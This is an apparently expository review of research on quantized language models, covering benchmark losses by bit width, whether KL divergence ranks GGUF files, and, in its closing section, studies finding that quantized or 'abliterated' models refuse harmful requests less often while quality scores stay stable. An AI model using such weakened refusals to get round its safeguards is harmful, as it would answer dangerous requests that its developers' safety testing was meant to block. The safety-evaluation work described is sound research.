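At 8 bits, model size makes almost no difference. At 4 bits, the smallest model loses 5 points and the largest loses 2. At 3 bits, the smallest loses 26 and the largest loses 10. These versions use one scale for a whole row of a weight matrix, which can be thousands of weights long. K-quants use a separate scale for each much shorter group of weights, so GGUF files score higher at 2 and 3 bits than these versions do. The comparison between sizes is more useful than the scores.

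Zheng and colleagues also conclude that Qwen3 loses more quality than Llama 3 at low bit widths. With 3-bit AWQ and shorter groups, perplexity on web text rose from 9.2 to 11.6 for Llama 3 8B, and from 10.4 to 23.8 for the Qwen3 8B base model. They suggest that more thorough training leaves a model with fewer redundant weights.

One of their own tables casts doubt on the size of this gap. It lists a perplexity of only 14.4 for the same Qwen3 model under 3-bit AWQ with one scale per row, a coarser method that should have given a worse result. If 14.4 is closer to the correct figure, perplexity rose by 38% for Qwen3 and 26% for Llama 3. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that newer models are more sensitive to quantization, although they may be.

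### Hard problems and long chains of reasoning

A model that reasons at length has more opportunities to go wrong. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of quantization on the smaller reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The table shows the change, in points, in the average score across five mathematics, science and programming benchmarks.

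| Model | Original | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −1.4 | −2.1 | −16.6 | −10.7 |
| 7B | 63.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −6.8 | −4.5 |
| 14B | 71.9 | −1.9 | −1.6 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| 32B | 74.5 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −3.2 | −4.8 |

These averages conceal large differences between tasks. For the 14-billion-weight model under AWQ, the individual scores were as follows.

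| Benchmark | Original | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| MATH-500 (mixed mathematics) | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.5 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 63.6 | 60.1 | 54.0 |
| AIME-120 (competition mathematics) | 55.8 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

The 3-bit model looks nearly lossless on the two easier mathematics sets, but it lost 8 to 10 points on competition problems and graduate science. The individual differences at 4 bits are too small to interpret, since 3.3 points on AIME-120 is four problems. But scores on all three harder benchmarks fell by more than scores on either of the easier ones.

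How a model was trained may also affect how much accuracy it loses. On AIME-120, QwQ-32B lost about 15 points when quantized to 3 bits, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model lost about 10. QwQ learned to reason through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), whereas DeepSeek's model learned from another model's answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference makes QwQ more sensitive to quantization, but two models are too few to establish it.

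Some of the loss occurs because quantized models keep reasoning after they reach the correct answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that in up to 52% of their failures, quantized models reached the correct answer at an intermediate step, then abandoned it. Their predictions differed most from the original models' on tokens such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where a model may change course. Liu and colleagues found that 4-bit models wrote answers about as long as the originals', while 3-bit models tended to write longer ones, especially at the smallest model size.

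When memory is limited, a large model at 3 bits can be a better choice than a smaller one at 16 bits. In the same study, two 32-billion-weight models at 3 bits each took up about as much space as a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits, roughly 14.5 GB, but scored about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

### Models with 671 billion weights

If larger models tolerate quantization better, the largest should lose the least at 2 bits. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, tested GGUF files of three DeepSeek models with 671 billion weights each. DeepSeek publishes these models at 8 bits, so the 8-bit version is the baseline. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks.

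| Model | Original | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | 2-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 83.5 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 82.6 (UD-Q2_K_XL) |
| V3 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.8 | 61.5 (Q2_K_L) |
| V3-0324 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 75.2 | 65.9 (Q2_K_L) |

The losses at 4 and 3 bits are small, and some may come from a difference in setup, because the researchers ran the quantized files themselves but queried the originals through online services. The losses for V3 and V3-0324 at 2 bits are too large to be explained by that difference. At 2 bits, V3 fell from 38.3% to 15.4% on AIME problems, although its MMLU score fell by only about 4 points.

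R1's 2-bit file lost less than one point on average, even though it has fewer bits per weight than the Q2_K_L files (2.70 compared with 2.91). Unsloth made it with its own mix of bit widths. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a standard 2-bit file of R1 or an Unsloth 2-bit file of V3, so we can't tell from their results whether the mix or the model made the difference. Patodiya's experiment is better evidence that how a file is quantized matters at 2 bits, because it kept the model the same.

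Zhao and colleagues also propose a 3-bit mix that gives more bits to a few sensitive layers. On R1 it averaged 83.0 at 3.59 bits per weight, compared with 81.4 for the larger Q3_K_M file. The result needs an outside check because they designed the mix themselves.

Their test of DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight reasoning model is more tightly controlled, since they ran the 16-bit original themselves. The original averaged 77.8, Q8_0 77.7, Q4_K_M 77.9 and Q3_K_M 77.4. Liu and colleagues found that the same model lost 3 to 5 points at 3 bits. The two tests share only some benchmarks, and Q3_K_M actually uses nearly 4 bits per weight, so much of the disagreement may come from treating it as a 3-bit format.

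Even large models can lose quality at 4 bits. MiniMax M2.5 has 230 billion weights, and its best 4-bit file still lost 6 points in The Kaitchup's tests.

### Other languages and long documents

Most of these benchmarks are in English, which usually makes up much of a model's training text. Zhao and colleagues also used two sets of Chinese exam questions, CMMLU and C-Eval. At 4 bits, the Chinese scores changed by about a point or less. At 2 bits, V3 and V3-0324 lost more on these tests than on the English MMLU, but R1's Unsloth file lost slightly less (see table).

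| Benchmark | V3, original | V3, Q2_K_L | V3-0324, original | V3-0324, Q2_K_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 88.1 | 84.3 | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 81.6 | 77.3 | 86.1 | 81.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 83.1 | 77.6 | 89.6 | 73.6 |

Language is probably not the whole explanation, because V3-0324 lost 16 points on one Chinese test and less than 5 on the other.

*Offline AI Modules* (Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami, 2026) tested three quantized models, each with roughly 2 to 5 billion weights, on sorting 400 news articles into four topics. There were 80 articles each in English, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba. None of the models was significantly less accurate at 8, 5 or 4 bits than before quantization. The only significant change was in Gemma-2-2B, whose accuracy rose from 81.8% to 86.0% at Q4_K_M.

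But that same Gemma file's perplexity rose less in English (3.3%) than in Hausa and Igbo (both 8.3%), Yoruba (6.4%) or Nigerian Pidgin (5.9%). The pattern was less clear in the other two models. Sorting articles into four topics is an easy task, and Afariogun and colleagues didn't measure how well the models write in these languages.

Automatic tests can also miss losses in quality that people notice. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues of compressed multilingual models. In that study, scores on automatic benchmarks in Japanese fell by 1.7% on average, while human judges who rated answers to realistic prompts reported a drop of 16.0%.

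Long documents are a different problem from long answers. Kurtić and colleagues found that models kept at least about 98% of their accuracy on long texts at 8 and 4 bits, while localbench measured its largest divergences on long documents. These findings are compatible because quantization can change a model's predictions without making its answer wrong. Neither result shows how accurately a 2-bit or 3-bit GGUF model answers questions about a long text.

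### Two verdicts on Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits

The evidence is mixed even for one popular model at one bit width. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B scores almost as well as the unquantized model in Kurt's average for the Q4_K_M file and on the easier leaderboard that Kurtić and colleagues used.

Other results from the same two studies look worse. The AWQ version lost 8% of the original's score on chat and coding tasks, and Kurt's Q4_K_M file did much worse at school mathematics when the answers also had to follow a fixed format.

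These findings are compatible because they concern different methods and tasks. A Q4_K_M file used for general knowledge or school mathematics is better described as "almost intact", while an AWQ version used for chat and programming is fairly described as "noticeably degraded". Kurt didn't test programming, so the study doesn't show whether the Q4_K_M file would share the AWQ version's weakness there.

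### How far the rule holds

At 8 bits, models of every size lose little quality in every language in these studies, as long as only the weights are rounded. The Qwen3 models lost at most half a point on MMLU at any size, and perplexity in the African languages rose by less than 0.8%.

There is less direct evidence for 6 bits, because most researchers test 8 bits and then skip to 4 or 5. Patodiya's rebuilt Q6_K file worked normally, and the 5-bit files in Afariogun and colleagues' study had no significant loss of accuracy. Six bits is unlikely to do much worse than 5, so it is reasonable to infer that 6-bit quantization is nearly lossless for models with at least two billion weights.

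Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, is usually safe for models with more than a billion weights on knowledge questions and ordinary problems. It is less safe for smaller models and on the hardest reasoning tasks, and a few models lose much more quality than their size would suggest.

At 2 bits, the loss varies widely between models and files. DeepSeek R1 lost about one point in one 2-bit file, V3 lost nearly nine points in another, and Ollama's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B stopped working until Patodiya added an importance matrix. Models with at least 7 billion weights kept more than 90% of their rare-word definitions at Q2_K, but no model with fewer than 2 billion kept more than about 80%.

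## Can distance measures rank files that are nearly as good as the original?

Divergence easily separates a nearly intact file from a ruined one. But users more often choose among several files that all work well, and rankings such as oobabooga's list of 87 Qwen files also sort these by divergence. That order helps them choose only if the file with lower divergence also tends to give better answers.

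Miloš Nikolić and three colleagues found in *Displacement Is Not Direction* that divergence predicts task scores well across all files, but not among the files closest to the original.

### Two models and 69 files

The researchers collected 28 public GGUF files of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from five uploaders and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B from three. The files had between 1.88 and 9.84 bits per weight. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts and uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. Devstral, made by Mistral, specializes in programming and uses all its weights for each token.

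They ran every file in llama.cpp on tests of programming (HumanEval and LiveCodeBench), instruction following (IFEval), tool calling (BFCL), school mathematics in text and in pictures (GSM8K and GSM8K-V) and general knowledge (MMLU). They also tested Devstral on MATH-500. The composite score is the plain average of the results. Qwen's composite leaves out MMLU because even the original often produced reasoning when the prompt called for only a letter, and the scoring program marked such answers wrong.

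The researchers measured each file's divergence on WikiText in 512-token windows, then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the files' order by divergence with their order by composite score. The correlation would be −1 if files with lower divergence always had higher composite scores, and about 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

| Group | Qwen files | Correlation | Devstral files | Correlation |
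|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 28 | −0.72 | 41 | −0.86 |
| Higher divergence | 11 | −0.80 | 25 | −0.94 |
| Near the original | 17 | 0.00 | 16 | −0.24 |

The near-original group, which the researchers call the silent zone, has divergences of up to 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. Neither correlation within this group is statistically significant. The strong correlation across all files therefore comes mainly from the damaged files, as a few of the Qwen files illustrate.

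| Qwen file | Uploader | Bits per weight | Divergence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD-Q5_K_XL | Unsloth | 6.14 | 0.008 | 0.724 |
| Q4_K_M | bartowski | 4.93 | 0.021 | 0.722 |
| APEX-Compact | mudler | 3.99 | 0.045 | 0.707 |
| IQ4_XS-4.15bpw | ByteShape | 4.15 | 0.050 | 0.731 |
| IQ3_S | AesSedai | 3.13 | 0.085 | 0.705 |
| IQ2_S-2.17bpw | ByteShape | 2.17 | 0.273 | 0.654 |

Changing the measure made no difference. The researchers tried 14 variants, including perplexity, top-token agreement, the median and upper percentiles of divergence, divergence on reply tokens only, and windows of 8,192 tokens. None had a correlation stronger than 0.25 in either near-original group. But the 14 results are far from independent, because such measures rank files in nearly the same order. In *QAM-W*, a paper on a new quantization method, Sharma and Dobek (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.99 between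 divergence and the change in perplexity across 37 combinations of method and model.

Individual benchmarks gave much the same result. Two of the 16 correlations within the near-original groups were significant, both for Qwen. One was −0.51 on GSM8K-V when the model reasoned before answering, and the other was −0.54 on MMLU, the test with the formatting problem. About one in 20 correlations would be significant by chance, so this is weak evidence that divergence can rank good files even on those two tests.

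### Gains, losses and the score

The explanation that Nikolić and colleagues offer divides flips into gains, where only the quantized file is right, and losses, where only the original is. On a test of N questions, the score changes by

(gains − losses) / N

Let V be the total number of flips, which they call the volume, and f the share of flips that are gains, which they call the direction. There are then fV gains and (1 − f)V losses, and the difference between them is V(2f − 1). So

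score change = V × (2f − 1) / N

If a file has 60 gains and 80 losses on 1,000 questions, the total number of changes (V) is 140, the share that are gains (f) is 0.43, and the score falls by 2 points. Other files could have the same V but different scores.

| Gains | Losses | V | f | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 140 | 0.43 | −2 points |
| 70 | 70 | 140 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80 | 60 | 140 | 0.57 | +2 points |

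This is an identity, so it holds for any file on any test that marks each question right or wrong. It is only approximate for BFCL and MMLU, whose official scores average over categories of unequal size.

Divergence should rise with V, since larger changes in the probabilities overturn more answers. It has no such link with f, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answers. Suppose the original assigns a probability of 52% to the right answer and 48% to a wrong one, and rounding changes these to 47% and 53%. The file loses a correct answer. If the original instead assigns 52% to the wrong answer and 48% to the right one, the same shift gains a correct answer. The divergence is 0.005 nats in both cases.

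The measurements fit this account. In the near-original groups, divergence correlated significantly with volume (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral) but not with direction (−0.14 and −0.41).

Among badly damaged files, the direction of the change does depend on divergence, because a working model gets many answers right and damage can turn them wrong. If the original solves 700 of 1,000 problems and a file produces only gibberish, the file loses 700 right answers and gains none. Across all files, the correlation between divergence and direction was −0.70 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral.

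The researchers suggest that the effect of a deviation also depends on the task. A deviation that would spoil a mathematical solution may not harm a program, because many different programs can solve the same coding problem.

### How the researchers chose the near-original group

Nikolić and colleagues found no significant correlation below their divergence limit partly because they set the limit so that the correlation there would not be significant. Even if they had chosen the limit another way, keeping only files with similar divergences would have weakened any correlation.

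They therefore repeated the analysis with a definition that doesn't use divergence. It counts a file as near the original if it keeps at least 99% of the original's composite score. The correlations were −0.07 across 18 Qwen files and −0.23 across 22 Devstral files, again not significant. This definition avoids the circularity but has its own bias, because it removes every file with a low score, including any whose higher divergence correctly indicated a loss.

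Grouping the files by size avoids both problems. Among the files in the paper's list with at least 4 bits per weight, the correlation between divergence and score is about +0.26 for 15 Qwen files and −0.32 for 24 Devstral files. Neither is significant, and the Qwen files with higher divergence scored slightly better. The finding therefore doesn't depend on the cutoff the researchers chose.

Whether distance measures can rank these files depends on how much loss a user will accept. Loosening the 99% rule to 98% made the correlation for Devstral significant, at −0.41. The correlation for Qwen became significant at 97.5%, where it was −0.55. Divergence thus begins to rank files once the comparison includes some that have lost about 2% of the original's score.

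### Whether there was anything to rank

The groups of near-original files are small, so the correlations within them are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral. These ranges allow for a moderately useful relationship, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown the true correlation to be zero.

The benchmarks may also be too imprecise to rank these files. In the Devstral group, Unsloth and bartowski each supplied a Q6_K, a Q5_K_M, a Q5_K_S and a Q4_K_M file. The two files of each type have the same size and almost the same divergence, so they should perform about equally well. Yet the Q6_K files scored 0.711 and 0.697, while the other three pairs differed by 0.002 or less.

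Together, these four differences imply that composite scores vary by about 0.005 (one standard deviation) between files that are practically the same. The scores of all 16 files in the group vary by about the same amount. The first figure is rough because it comes mostly from one pair, but it suggests that the benchmarks detected no real differences in quality within the group. If so, the order of the scores was mostly noise, and no measure could have predicted it.

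This weakens the claim that divergence misses real differences between good files, but the practical advice still holds. If the files are effectively tied, a slightly lower divergence is no reason to choose a larger or slower file.

Sharma and Dobek, who are outside Nikolić's group, found similar results with versions of Llama 2 7B made by several methods, none of them GGUF. Among the four versions with 4 to 8 bits per weight, divergence varied about 30-fold, from 0.0009 to 0.029, but average scores on six tasks stayed between 69.9% and 70.3%. The original averaged 69.9%. Two 2-bit versions had divergences of 0.12 and 0.13 and scored about 68%. Sharma and Dobek advise treating differences of less than 2 to 3 points on a single task as ties.

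Schwartz, a computer security researcher, found that divergence didn't reliably predict how well quantized files of the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B performed as coding agents. Migdał's AIME results are consistent with this, because the two divergence thresholds separate good files from bad ones but don't rank the files within either group.

### ByteShape's interest in the result

All four researchers work at ByteShape. The company publishes quantized files made with its method, ShapeLearn, which learns a data type for each tensor, according to ByteShape's *Qwen-Image-2512 GGUF (ShapeLearn Quantized)*. ByteShape made ten of the 28 Qwen files and eight of the 41 Devstral files in the study.

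ByteShape benefits if users stop ranking Qwen files by divergence. Its file with 4.15 bits per weight had the highest composite score of all 28 files but ranked 16th on divergence among the 17 near-original files. Its divergence was 0.050, compared with 0.033 for Unsloth's UD-IQ4_NL, which has 4.16 bits per weight. The benefit to ByteShape is less clear for Devstral, because its file with 4.04 bits per weight had a lower divergence than Unsloth's file with 4.02.

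The paper lists the size, divergence and composite of every file, so outsiders can check how much ByteShape's files affect the result. Removing its two files from the near-original Qwen group changes the correlation from 0.00 to about −0.28, which is close to the Devstral figure and still not significant. ByteShape's files therefore partly explain why the correlation is so close to zero, but there is no clear ranking even without them.

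In another experiment in the paper, the researchers measured divergence separately for each LiveCodeBench problem and paired one ByteShape file with each of five others. For each pair, they looked at the 163 to 190 problems that only one of the two files had solved. Choosing the file with the lower divergence on each problem picked the successful one only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. But the ByteShape file has a higher overall divergence than the other five, so this rule probably chose the other file on most problems. The result may mainly show that this ByteShape file is good at programming.

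For five Qwen files nearly as good as the original, average divergence was 8% to 22% higher on the problems a file failed than on those it solved. That difference is real but too small to identify which answers are wrong.

### PRISM

A low-cost measure could also use a model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, derive a limit on how much quantization can change a model's loss, which is the average negative log-probability it gives to the correct answer's tokens:

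|loss of original − loss of file| ≤ K √( (ρ₀ − ρ₁)² + 2ρ₀ρ₁(1 − Ω) ) + γ

The formula compares the features, the numbers that reach the model's output layer, in the original and the quantized file. Their typical size is ρ₀ in the original and ρ₁ in the file. Ω measures how similar their patterns are, and it equals 1 when they are identical apart from size. The constant K comes from the original's output layer, and γ measures how much quantization changed that layer. Readers can therefore trace the possible damage to changes in the features' size, their pattern or the output layer.

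Lin and Sun tested distance measures on public GGUF files from uploaders such as bartowski and mradermacher, and on GPTQ and bitsandbytes versions. Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base on five benchmarks, with 512 examples from each. The models scored the reference answers instead of generating their own. The table shows some of the Llama results on MMLU.

| File | Limit from the formula | Actual change in loss |
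|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 23.0 | 0.0002 |
| Q6_K | 56.7 | 0.0049 |
| Q4_K_M | 98.1 | 0.0356 |
| Q2_K | 267.7 | 0.3658 |

The limit is far too high to serve as an estimate, at about 2,750 times the actual change for Q4_K_M, but it ranks the files in roughly the right order. Its rank correlation with the actual change averaged 0.875 across the ten combinations of model and benchmark. With only eight examples per benchmark, its correlation for the Llama versions was still 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the change in loss measured on the same examples.

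These correlations don't contradict Nikolić and colleagues, because Lin and Sun's formula predicts only the size of the change in loss, not its direction. A file that gives the correct answers more probability therefore counts the same as one that gives them equally less. The main experiment also included 2-bit and 3-bit files, whose large losses make ranking easier. For the chat version of Qwen3-8B, Lin and Sun tested only files with 4 or more bits. The correlation was −0.02 on GSM8K, where the loss barely changed, but 0.53 to 0.85 on the other four benchmarks.

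Lin and Sun write that their method is "not a substitute for evaluation" and recommend using it to decide which versions to test first. The method can also help an uploader find the source of a change. In the Q6_K file of Qwen3-8B-Base, the output layer accounted for about three quarters of the limit on one benchmark, so an uploader might store that layer more precisely.

### Staying close to the original as a goal

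Measuring divergence is still a quick way to find serious damage, and Nikolić and colleagues recommend it for that. The Devstral files with divergences above 1 had composite scores of 0.35 or less, compared with about 0.70 for the near-original group. A user can rule out such files in minutes and run the slower task tests only on the rest.

The blog post *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) gives a rough KL divergence scale for Qwen-type chat models: 0.001 to 0.005 for a well-made 6-bit file, 0.01 to 0.05 for typical 4-bit files, and substantial change above 0.1. It calls these bands "ranking aids, not quality verdicts". The two Qwen and Devstral comparisons support that warning and suggest that ranking files within the lower bands does little to predict their task scores.

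Some users, however, want the original's behaviour as well as its score. *Why Maybe We're Measuring LLM Compression Wrong*, a post on Hugging Face, argues that a compressed model should behave as much like the original as possible, including in its reasoning, personality and the effects of its safety training. On this view, 70 gains and 70 losses are 140 unwanted changes, even though the score stays the same. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Akcora and Leung (2026) propose measuring correctness agreement, the overlap between the questions two models answer correctly. Like Dutta and colleagues, they found changes that accuracy and perplexity had missed.

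A company that has tested the original Qwen model in its own software and wants a smaller copy that gives the same answers has good reason to prefer Unsloth's UD-Q5_K_XL to ByteShape's 4.15-bit file. The Unsloth file's divergence is a sixth as large, and divergence is linked to the number of flips. Someone who only wants correct answers could take ByteShape's file, which is about a third smaller and scored at least as well.

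## Does a file that keeps its quality keep its safety behaviour?

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually check that the original, unquantized version declines dangerous requests. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, notes that people apply the result to quantized copies and rarely repeat the test. Benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge contain few or no requests that a model should decline, so a file could stop declining many dangerous requests and still get the same score.

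### What safety tests measure

The most direct test is to send a model harmful requests and count how many it declines. AdvBench is a widely used set of such requests. Do-Not-Answer, one of the tests in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), has 939 instructions that a model should refuse. Some researchers instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Jailbreak tests disguise the request, for example as role-play.

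A file that refused every request would get a perfect score on these tests. XSTest and OKTest check for this fault with harmless questions that use alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) uses both sets as a control, comparing them with 313 forbidden requests to see whether a model's internal activity differs between harmless and forbidden requests before it begins to answer.

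Safety studies often cover truthfulness and bias as well. They may use TruthfulQA for truthfulness and BBQ for bias. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about social groups.

Multiple-choice tests such as SafetyBench measure whether a model can pick out the safe answer, not whether its own answers are safe. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested an "abliterated" Llama 3.1 8B, altered to stop refusing requests. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, the same as the original, but on open-ended requests 63.3% of its answers were safe, compared with 93.1% for the original.

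Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Pattern matching, which searches for stock phrases, takes little compute but misses unusual wording. A judge model reads the whole answer. The choice of method can affect the measured refusal rate more than quantization does. In Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), an unreviewed report from a project that tests models on consumer hardware, an 8-bit Mistral 7B refused 23.6% of harmful requests according to pattern matching and 91.3% according to a judge model.

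### Kadadekar's 51 comparisons

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether a file with stable quality also keeps its refusals. It covers two sizes of Llama 3.2, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, which range from 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. The study compares 51 combinations of model and format: six baselines, 34 GGUF files from Q8_0 to Q2_K, five AWQ versions and six GPTQ versions. The baseline is the 16-bit original for the four smaller models but Q8_0 for the two larger ones, so the study shows what 8-bit quantization changes only for the smaller four.

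Every version received 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality prompts included summaries, questions and programming tasks. The safety prompts were 100 requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreaks, 198 bias questions and 50 truthfulness questions. The temperature was always 0.

Kadadekar classified a row as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine rows met the definition and a tenth narrowly missed it. The main table uses pattern matching to measure refusal and BERTScore to measure quality. BERTScore compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer by meaning. Chimeraforge's report describes the same 51 rows and the same number of safety responses, and also gives a judge's figures for most of the rows.

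| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal, pattern matching | Change in refusal, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 | |
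| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 | −3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 | −3.7 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 | −8.4 |

The study has only 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, but they account for seven of its nine hidden dangers. The other four AWQ and GPTQ versions, all of Qwen2.5, also refused less. BERTScore fell by 13 to 14 points in the two versions of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen, so a quality test would have given a warning.

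Kadadekar's summary by format uses the judge's refusal counts and gives the largest change in either direction, but the last column below shows only losses. Its figures for Q4_K_M, Q3_K_S and Q2_K come from Chimeraforge's results for each model.

| Format | Rows | Hidden dangers | Largest judged change, points | Largest judged loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 | |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.82 | |
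| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 | |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 | 1.3 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.18 | 3.6 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus the near miss | 16.36 | 8.9 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.82 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.36 | 51.36 |

Phi-2's refusal rate rose from 70.0% to 72.7% at Q4_K_M and 78.2% at Q3_K_S, which matches the reported changes of 2.73 and 8.18 points. The AWQ and GPTQ figures must be losses, because every baseline refused at least 70% of the requests and so could gain at most 30 points. They probably come from the two larger models, since the smaller ones lost at most 37.4 points under AWQ and 44.3 under GPTQ. The largest change at Q2_K is 9.09 points in Chimeraforge but 16.36 in Kadadekar's paper, and it isn't clear why they differ.

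### How strong the warning about GGUF files is

The results in the three GGUF rows of the first table come from pattern matching. According to the judge, the refusal rates fell by 3.6, 3.7 and 8.4 points, so none would reach Kadadekar's threshold of 10. For Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S, pattern matching gave a drop of 13.64 points and the judge gave 3.6, probably because the model still refused but in words the patterns did not cover.

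Judges make mistakes too. At Q2_K, pattern matching counted 36.8% of the same Llama's replies as refusals, while the judge counted 97.7%. Patodiya found that Ollama's Q2_K file of this model could not write working code, so the judge may have counted gibberish as refusal.

Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. It agreed with the first judge, Gemma 3 12B, on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that all ten rows kept their classification. This does little to support the GGUF rows because, going by the numbers, their classification appears to rest on pattern matching, which a change of judge can't affect. Both judges are language models, and no person checked their labels. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137* acknowledges that its automatic classifiers and judges agreed little better than chance on AdvBench.

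Kadadekar's deployment rules reject one of the six Q4_K_M files, Phi-2, so the paper doesn't treat the format as safe for every model. According to Chimeraforge, the file was rejected because its truthfulness score rose by 11 points. The truthfulness test has 50 questions, and Chimeraforge calculates that it can't reliably detect changes smaller than 27.7 points. The rejection is therefore not evidence about refusal, and the rise may well be noise.

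### How far AWQ and GPTQ caused the losses

The AWQ and GPTQ losses are much larger, and the judge also found a loss in all seven versions for which Chimeraforge lists the judge's figures. The cause is doubtful, because the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B gained 8.5 points on BERTScore and 27 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference. Rounding a model's weights is unlikely to raise its scores that much, so something else probably changed.

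Chimeraforge attributes the gains to the model writing fluent harmful answers instead of short refusals. That doesn't fit the design, because Kadadekar measured quality on a separate set of ordinary tasks. A difference in software is a more plausible explanation. The GGUF files ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in Transformers, a general-purpose library for running models. Ollama normally applies the model's chat template automatically, but a program that uses Transformers has to do so itself. A missing or different template could change both the style of the answers and the refusals. Phi-2's GPTQ version, for example, most often opened with "answer 1 research and identify", which looks more like the continuation of a document than a reply.

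Software can't explain all the differences in refusal rates, because the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B both ran in Transformers. The judge counted refusals to 75.5% of requests for one and 62.3% for the other, so at least one of the two methods changed the model's behaviour. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers with the same prompts would show how much of the remaining loss comes from quantization.

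Kadadekar made the AWQ and GPTQ versions with default settings, so the results may not apply to popular uploads. "Quality" also has a narrower meaning here than in the task tests described earlier, because BERTScore and ROUGE-L measure how similar an answer is to a reference, not whether it is correct. Whether a model appears to keep its quality can also depend on the measure. Phi-2's GPTQ version improved on both BERTScore and ROUGE-L but lost 6 points on coherence.

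The paper's broader statistical argument is weaker than its individual cases. Kadadekar correlated quality with safety across the versions of each of six models, using 36 pairs of measures. Every pair had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. We would expect mixed signs if quality and safety were unrelated, or if the data were too noisy to show a relationship. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, all six models would have the same sign for a given pair only about 3% of the time.

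Kadadekar also looked for a quicker warning sign. Damaged versions tended to write longer refusals with more varied opening words. An index of four such features flagged all ten rows in the first table for further testing and rated 23 of the 45 non-baseline rows low-risk. However, Kadadekar set the index's weights and thresholds on the same 45 rows, and a tester must collect a model's refusals before calculating the index.

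Measurements inside the models did not identify the dangerous versions. Quantization barely changed the direction in a model's activations that researchers associate with refusal. Cosine similarity with the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every version, even where refusals had dropped sharply. Prosvirnin and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which a model's activations still represent the danger but the model answers anyway.

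### Two studies with smaller losses

Kharinaev and colleagues checked their judge against people. They quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to 4 and 2 bits with AWQ and three research methods (QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM), and they report 24 evaluation settings. None of the four methods is a GGUF format.

OpenSafetyMini is a harder test, with 1,067 English questions taken from an older set, XSafety. GPT-4o estimated how likely a model would be to decline each XSafety question, and the new test keeps those with an average above 50%, except for poor questions removed by hand. Five people with linguistics degrees rated answers from four versions of Llama, and the judge model, Gemma 2 27B, agreed with them 92% of the time. The table shows the share of answers that the judge rated safe.

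| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
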